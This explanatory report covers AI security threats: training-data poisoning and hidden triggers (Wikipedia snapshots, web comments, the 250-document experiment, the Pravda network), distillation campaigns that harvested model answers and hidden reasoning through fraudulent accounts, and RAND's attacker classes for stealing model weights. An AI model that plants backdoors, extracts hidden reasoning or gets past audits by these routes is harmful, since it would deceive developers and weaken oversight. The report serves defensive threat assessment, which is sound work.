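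Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy made before the vandalism is removed preserves it permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in such a copy, though they thought blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep the real figure lower.

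After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the ten image collections added a hash for each picture. This blocks the attack, but a downloader that checks the hashes also rejects pictures that changed for innocent reasons. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Three collections released after the warning had no hashes at all. Hashes don't work for text gathered from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

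Graf and colleagues studied that harder case by simulating comments on other people's websites. They estimated that about 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through a typical developer's filters. Multiplied together, these estimates mean that about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would end up poisoned in the training set. They concluded that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones in, which is a scale spammers do operate at.

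The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Attackers don't have to choose pages at random, but the simulation ignored the spam protection that many sites have. More importantly, the comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims in their test survived.

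### The Pravda network and the chatbots

The best-known evidence that somebody wants to do this comes from the Pravda network, a state-backed propaganda campaign. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for the company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argued that its real audience was AI systems. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that people in this circle have had the idea, but weaker evidence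 of what the network's operators intend.

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each several times, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. They complained that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had confused repeating a claim with flagging it. The last complaint is hard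 to reconcile with the breakdown above, which counts the two separately.

The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 bad answers came from those five questions, their rate would be 13%, well below a third. The rest of the difference could come from the other six chatbots, from stricter or looser marking, or from changes developers made in the weeks after NewsGuard's report. An informal re-test published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda sources, though its author called it anecdotal.

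Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published almost nothing. All 34 citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media hadn't covered, and none from the three questions about widely debunked claims. A chatbot that searches the web for such a detail may find only Pravda. This explanation fits their data well, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that data voids and manipulation both play a part. Alyukov and colleagues think a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year may be able to fill data voids without concentrating on obscure topics.

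Neither study tested whether the articles had changed what a model learned in training. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just looked it up. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of "retrieved data", but later accounts, such as the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, treated the audit as evidence about training data. The difference matters for defence because a developer can remove a site from search results within a day, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

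The 250 documents taught a response to a phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, while Pravda's 3.6 million articles compete with everything else that people write about the war in Ukraine. Comparing the two counts therefore doesn't show that Pravda has passed the threshold. The experiment by Graf and colleagues on company preferences is the closer comparison, and most of the effect there faded with later training.

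### Judging a threat that is feasible but rarely seen

Nobody has shown that one attacker could combine the price from the image collections, the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment, the 92.7% success rate from the agents and the motive from Pravda into a single frightening attack. For each harmful behaviour, a sound assessment separately examines how much poison it needs, how that poison would get in, whether it would survive later training, and who would want the result.

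The likely attackers are then different. Website owners who don't want AI systems to use their pages are best placed to plant gibberish, because they control text that developers already collect. Thousands of the prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web had much the same purpose. Criminals have little reason to wait months for a new model that may not contain their poison when a malicious package works the same day. A company trying to damage a rival through the public web could easily poison its own models too. An intelligence service can wait, and might prefer to place someone at a contractor that produces fine-tuning data, where the poison wouldn't have to pass through the web. Souly and colleagues mention this route but say that researchers know less about how practical it is.

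How strongly the lack of known cases suggests that an attack hasn't happened depends on the type of attack. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the lapsed addresses; the one suspicious address was showing advertisements. But they checked only two image collections, up to 2022. Anyone can question a chatbot, so a propaganda campaign that had substantially changed the leading models would be fairly easy to notice. The low rates that Alyukov and colleagues found are therefore evidence that none has. But a hidden trigger does nothing until someone uses it, so years without an incident would not show whether one exists.

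Screening the data for poison before training is more promising than testing the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), an AI model that screened the training data picked out planted samples, while tests of the trained model mostly missed the resulting behaviour.

An imperfect filter can probably stop the smallest attacks, although Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything because so few poisoned documents are enough. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents of the length used in the experiment. If a filter caught 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly removed one ordinary document in a thousand, the developer would lose about 155,000 harmless documents, which hardly matters, and 25 of the 250 poisoned ones would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to work. If the attacker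 planted 2,500 documents, though, the same filter would leave 250, which was enough for the attack to work in the experiment.

The defender also benefits from moving second. Someone attacking a chatbot with prompt injections can study the defence and try again, but a poisoner has to publish first, and the developer can then inspect the data with whatever tools exist by the time training starts. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. Developers who publish their filters lose part of this advantage, because an attacker can test the poisoned text against the filters before publishing it.

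Some defences take so little effort that they are worth adopting without knowing how likely an attack is. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a list is easy to make, although its owner has to keep adding new addresses. A record of each document's source would let a developer trace a trigger after someone discovers it. Limits on what an agent may do without approval, which companies need anyway because of prompt injection, would also stop many planted commands. More demanding measures, such as training only on text from trusted publishers, are harder to justify on present evidence. The case for them would be much stronger if someone used a few hundred documents to plant a harmful behaviour in a large model and the behaviour still worked reliably after normal safety training.

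## Copying a model through its public interface: the distillation campaigns

In distillation, a developer trains one model on text generated by another. A developer can distill somebody else's model without breaking in, because the owner sells access to its answers. In 2026, American AI companies and three US agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers this way.

### What the copier gets

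The developer sends a large set of questions or tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and keeps the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, includes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A teacher can also mark the student's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

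A distiller gets only a collection of the model's answers, while someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model of its own to train on those answers, and that model improves mainly at whatever the questions covered. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do and still requires advanced computing power.

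The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation by whether the teacher model's owner agreed to it. The training is the same in both cases.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers got access anyway, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible.

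| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries to suit censors | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

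MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also rush to try new models, so this shift is weaker evidence than the match with MiniMax's product plans.

Anthropic said other companies had in some cases seen the same people at work on their platforms. But it described its evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it presented the findings as support for export controls it already favoured.

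### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation (2026). The agencies accuse the three companies Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For example, they allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

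The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them. The documents Reuters reviewed are consistent with awareness rather than direction. AsiaOne reports that the government encourages distillation in general, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

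The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company used, but some details don't fit together. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before several of the 12 existed. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in the second half of that year, after the alleged distillation period. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the lists.

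The agencies also infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. That doesn't follow, because the size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the answers, not how much the answers improved its model. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July. The operators wanted what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task before answering, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI connected parts of the campaign to people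 associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. In October, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw that exposed this hidden reasoning and could have made such copying cheaper.

### Why buying answers pays

DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.6 million for V3 and stated in its technical report that this covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. Many people still took the figure as the cost of building a leading model. NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

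Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so outsiders can only guess what the answers cost. If each answer ran to 10,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, it would cost 15 cents, and 16 million of them would cost $2.4 million. If human experts charged $50 per worked answer, the same number would cost $800 million. No company would order that many from people, but the difference in price per answer explains why distillation is attractive.

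Real distillers may pay less than the list price. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscriber pays a fixed fee, so each extra answer costs nothing until the account reaches its limit. But distillers still have to pay to train the model that learns from the answers. They save mainly on expert labour and on experiments that the teacher's developer has already paid for.

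Restrictions on chips make this saving more valuable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that US export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, and that its developers are looking for ways around it. According to AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it many times. This is another case of what NIST calls threat shifting, since developers who have more trouble buying chips have more reason to pay for another model's answers.

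Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips, because distillation on this scale also needs those chips. This is partly right, since the controls limit how much training a distiller can do. But they do little to stop anyone from collecting the original model's answers, which come from computers that its American developer runs or rents.

Refusing to sell to China has had mixed results too. A House committee found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The restriction may also make distillers harder to spot. A Chinese programmer who only wants help with some code has to use the same resellers, so evidence that an account belongs to a hidden Chinese user is only weak evidence of distillation.

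The newsletter Interconnect suggests a motive that has less to do with China, which is that independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax lack good data. A developer inside a large technology group can learn from the group's other businesses. This would explain why Anthropic first named those three developers, but not why the agencies later added Alibaba, which has plenty of such businesses.

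### Whether it is theft

US Commerce Department officials raised some of these complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. After the September advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

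Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Breaking a contract is different from stealing. However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes the security entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch calling the practice "theft via distillation". The journal argues that the US government already has legal powers it could use against distillers.

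Opening thousands of accounts under false names to collect a model's answers is deception, whatever the answers are for, and is the strongest part of the American case. It is less clear that training on those answers takes something that belongs to the model's owner. American developers are in an awkward position to argue that it does. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media companies are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Critics can fairly ask why these developers should be free to train on a novel if others aren't free to train on a chatbot's answers.

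The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts could be true of different companies, and neither side has published a comparison that would settle the question. The quantity of text doesn't help much in judging distillation's effect either. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions in a modern training set, but the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 well-chosen examples worth using.

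Everyone quoted so far has an interest in the answer. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the US government to act, and that Trump officials then threatened sanctions. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington has used the issue to align its own agencies and Congress behind a common AI policy, which may well be true but has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake.

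### Finding a distiller among the customers

In Anthropic's example of a typical request, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might send the same request. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

The number of requests from each account may not look odd either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, or roughly seven a day if the campaigns lasted three months, and many programmers send more. A defender therefore has to look across accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts. One company still sees only part of a campaign that uses several companies' models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information, as Built In's *America’s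 Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports.

Distillers are rare among customers, so even an accurate detector can flag many honest users. If a company has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. About 30% of the flagged accounts would be honest.

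Banning whole networks of accounts creates a similar problem. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI has banned thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts in a week. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Banning that network would also cut off those customers, some of whom may not have known their supplier was breaking the rules. The reseller replaces each banned account with a new one, so a high number of bans doesn't show that a defence is working.

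Stricter checks on new accounts also make it harder for real students, researchers and founders to sign up. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers had abused these routes most often. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

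Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at security tasks than those trained on summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

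That is a large improvement, but a distiller can try millions of times. If 0.2% of requests succeeded, a campaign the size of Moonshot's (3.4 million requests) would still collect 6,800 pieces of reasoning, more than the 5,000 answers behind the Shanghai project. The campaign would have to avoid detection long enough to send all its requests, so companies combine this defence with bans.

O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and someone who sees that sign early can stop the agent before it deletes anything. Hiding the reasoning to prevent distillation can therefore make accidents more likely, and a company that assesses the two risks separately won't notice the trade-off.

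NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. In the example above, this would happen to 10,000 honest accounts. The agencies say that advanced distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most ordinary customers don't run these checks, so they are more likely to be fooled than advanced distillers are.

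Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut to the 16 million exchanges in the February report would leave 1.6 million, and a 99% cut would leave 160,000, which is still slightly more than Anthropic counted for DeepSeek. Anthropic also can't measure what it fails to detect, so a distiller who had learned to look like an ordinary customer would make the defence appear more successful than it was.

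### A loss that is hard to measure

An assessor who considered only accidents would have seen nothing wrong in these campaigns, because the service stayed up, the model gave good answers and usage grew. An assessor looking for intruders would have done little better, because the attackers didn't need to steal a password or break into a server. The attacker may be a paying customer, and the sales team may record the extra usage as growth. To find such an attack, the assessor has to ask what someone could do with many individually harmless answers and who would want to do it.

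The company then has to decide how much the attack matters. Threat is usually the most uncertain term in RAND's formula, but here it is close to certain if the accusations are even roughly right. A company can estimate its vulnerability from its own traffic, at least for the campaigns it detects. The consequence is harder to estimate, because the victim still has its model and may even have made money from the answers.

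A developer whose model is copied loses future business. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-July Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, and that they are far cheaper than American ones. If an American developer lost $1 billion in sales to a Chinese rival, distillation would account for $100 million of that loss if it explained 10% of the rival's success, and $600 million if it explained 60%. The US official and the people who know the Chinese developers disagree about how large that share is.

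Distillation might also harm people with no connection to either company. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so they could give criminals or armies abilities that the original developer tried to restrict. OpenAI's experiment shows that security skills can pass from a teacher model to its student, but it doesn't measure how much more damage anyone has done with them. Without such an estimate, a company can't judge whether hiding a model's reasoning from every honest customer is justified, even if it knows how many accounts it has banned.

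## Theft of model weights: RAND's five classes of attacker

An attacker who can steal a model's weights does not need to distil it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND assessed who could steal a leading model's weights, how they could do it, and what it would take to stop them. It is the fullest public assessment in AI that starts from the attacker.

### Why weights are worth stealing

Leading models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas generating a thousand tokens cost less than half a cent. At that price, a thief with a copy of GPT-4 could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for what OpenAI spent on training it. The thief might also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but could perhaps infer it from the weights.

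The thief also escapes the owner's supervision. They can remove the model's refusals with further training, as the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

How long a stolen model stays useful depends on what the thief wants. A state or competitor trying to keep up benefits less from the theft whenever a better model comes out, although Nevo thinks the theft could still put it years ahead of where it would have been. For someone who wants to use the model for one terrible attack, it stays just as useful after better models come out.

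RAND counts one or perhaps two leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, and nobody could undo the leaks. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Each extra copy of a model's weights gives a thief another opportunity, especially if the company guards it less carefully than the main one. An assessor who thought only about accidents might recommend more backup copies to avoid losing the weights. RAND recommends keeping every copy on a small number of closely monitored systems. This is practical because the files are very large and few employees need to read them in full.

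### Five classes of operation

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
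| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the powers of a state | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

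Each class describes an operation, so the same organisation can run operations of different classes. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones, and a skilled criminal group that attacks at random counts as OC2. In NIST's terms, the scale combines capability with targeting, because an operation's class depends on both the attacker's resources and how much the attacker is willing to spend on one victim. TeamPCP's attack on LiteLLM might rank as OC2, even if the group could have mounted an OC3 operation against a victim it particularly wanted.

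The budgets for OC3 and OC4 operations both work out to $100,000 per person, so money alone doesn't explain the difference between the two classes. An OC4 operation also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and professionals who recruit spies or get into buildings.

### How RAND scored the routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, six were government national security staff and six came from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts and two specialized in insider threats.

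From these interviews and published evidence, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the primary security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (working through people, for example by bribing them). RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret.

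The experts then scored every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. In RAND's published scores, 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Counting the scores shows that an attacker's options grow quickly from one class to the next.

| Class | Routes scored above 1 (of 38) | Routes scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
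| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The number of available routes rises most from OC2 to OC3, the first class to include insiders. Beyond OC3, attackers gain fewer new routes but become much more likely to succeed with the ones they have.

Each score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds by one route against an average technology company that has only the security measures everybody has. The chance should be lower against a well-defended AI developer. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

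The scores don't directly give the chance of a theft, which also depends on how many steps the theft takes and how many routes the attacker has for each. Suppose a theft takes three steps and the attacker has a 60% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attacker completes all three 22% of the time. If the attacker has two independent routes for every step, each with a 60% chance, the figure rises to 59%.

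The scores are also conditional on somebody wanting the weights. They partly reflect motive, since a route is scored as less feasible if its cost or risk would put attackers off. But they don't include an estimate of how many operations a company will face, which is a large part of "threat" in RAND's older formula.

### From scores to security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the operation class with the same number, OC1 to OC5. It generally places a protection at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route the protection guards against. For example, every human intelligence route scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, but bribery scores 4 for OC3, so protections against bribery start at SL3.

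SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial products and sensible habits. At SL2 the company follows industry best practices throughout and keeps the weights off laptops. At SL3 it sharply limits who can reach the weights and what they can do with them, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and has two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers, and security at critical points can't rely on software alone. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must stay on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model.

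RAND describes the first four security levels as "likely" to stop most or all attacks from the matching class of attacker, but says only that a system at the fifth level, SL5, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the security measures still missing might take about five years to develop and install. RAND designed the levels to fit the voluntary policies in which AI companies promise stronger security for more dangerous models.

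Under the rule for assigning protections, a route that works for 15% of OC2 operations doesn't require any protection at SL2, because a score of 1 covers every chance up to 20%. That may be acceptable if a company expects one such operation, but not if it expects dozens.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that all of 20 attempts fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

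1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

RAND notes that its scores apply to single operations and that the combined chance is higher when many attackers try.

Nevo does a similar calculation for employees. If a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each person won't leak them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence. With ten people, the chance of a leak would be about 18%. This is a strong argument for limiting access, although some of RAND's experts thought that cutting the number to the low tens was unnecessary or impractical.

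Both calculations assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because twenty attacks on one company all meet the same defences. If a quarter of companies have a weakness that gives each attempt a 20% chance of success, and the others have no weakness, the average chance per attempt is still 5%. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on a randomly chosen company succeeds is only about 25%, because every attempt fails at three-quarters of companies.

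Learning can instead raise the figure. If an attacker starts with a 5% chance and each failure adds one percentage point, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts is 96%. Defenders may also learn from the failures they notice. The 64% figure is therefore a reason not to dismiss a 5% chance, rather than a forecast of how often attackers will succeed.

Employees' loyalties aren't independent either, because a bitter dispute over the company's direction could make many of them less loyal at the same time. A foreign intelligence service would also look for someone with debts or a grievance rather than approach staff at random.

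### Why detected attacks understate the threat

Records of past attacks can lead a company to underestimate its risk, because they contain only the attacks somebody detected, and the most capable attackers are the hardest to detect. RAND reports that most advanced attackers, such as state groups, remain undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

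Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks on an industry and states carry out 20. If defenders detect 60% of the criminal attacks and 5% of the state attacks, they will record 60 criminal attacks and one state attack. States would then seem responsible for less than 2% of attacks, although their true share is 17%.

The SolarWinds attack, which Nevo describes, shows how long an attack can go undetected. Attackers widely believed to work for Russian intelligence put backdoors into about 18,000 organisations through a software supplier's updates. They then chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Investigators estimated that the attackers had access for about 14 months before they were detected, and a count of known attacks during that time would have missed the whole operation.

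RAND gives other reasons why its scores may be too low. Some routes are probably unknown to its experts, and attackers will invent more. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to keep its weights from its own country's government if that government was willing to use its powers at home.

Outsiders can't check what the national security experts said, and the argument shows the direction of the error but not its size. Still, it means that a developer can't treat a clean record as good evidence that no state has tried to steal the weights, though it doesn't justify assuming that a state has already taken them.

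### Why the price of one attack misleads

Security teams often estimate the cost of an attack and compare it with what the attacker would gain. In RAND's example, someone might buy or develop a way to exploit a flaw in the Chrome browser for $500,000. A company whose files are worth $100,000 to a thief might conclude that nobody would spend that much to steal them.

That reasoning is sound for a criminal who would have to buy the flaw for this one job. But a state may already own the flaw from an earlier operation, so its only costs are staff time and the expected loss if the victim discovers the flaw and gets it fixed. If the chance of that is 2%, using a $500,000 flaw again costs the state about $10,000 plus labour, which makes the company's files well worth stealing.

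States can also get flaws without buying them. According to Nevo, Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. A capable attacker could also get a steady supply of flaws by breaking into the systems people use to report them to software companies.

RAND's classes partly allow for this by listing attackers' existing resources separately from their budget for the operation. A company that considers only the budgets will underestimate OC4 and OC5. The risk of exposure gives states a reason to save their best tools for important targets, but the weights of a leading model would probably be important enough.

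### Where the scale is weak

RAND acknowledges that it has reduced funding, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure to a single scale, on which each class can do everything the classes below it can. Real attackers can be strong in one of these areas and weak in the others. A researcher with permission to use the weights, but no budget or hacking skill, may be closer to stealing them than 100 foreign agents. NIST's separate scales for capability, intent and targeting preserve more of this information, but are harder to turn into a list of protections.

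The grouping in OC3 is the clearest example. RAND puts insiders together with crime syndicates because defending against either costs roughly the same, although the measures only partly overlap. Companies that reach SL3 get both sets of measures. But even a start-up too small to attract organised criminals has employees who could steal its weights, and if it stops at SL2 it gets no protection designed for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

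The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and the protections in SL1 and SL2, but much less about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, spending on SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary, and if the second is right, it is nearly useless against OC5.

The published scores don't show this disagreement because each is a rough average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. An average can also obscure the judgment of the expert who knows most. If nine experts give a route 1 and a tenth, who has seen a state use it, gives it 5, the average is 1.4, which rounds to 1 and triggers no protection. RAND disregarded scores that existing evidence contradicted, but this safeguard probably works less well when the evidence is secret.

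Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific routes were, and RAND marked all five routes as likely to change quickly. The experts gave distillation only a 20–40% chance of success for OC3 and OC4 attackers. That estimate may have been too low, given the campaigns that American developers reported two years later.

### Stealing ideas instead of files

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's method from model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These ideas are valuable because AI progress depends on them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

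A company can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for anyone trying to move a very large file, but it can't protect an idea this way because the idea exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the shortest. Participants in the study thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

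Ideas and weights also attract different thieves. Almost anyone with suitable computers can use stolen weights, but a training method is useful only to someone who can train a model or sell the method to someone who can. A competitor or a state with its own AI industry might value the method more than the weights, because it can use the method in every later model. Other ideas lose their value within weeks, once somebody else discovers them or finds something better.

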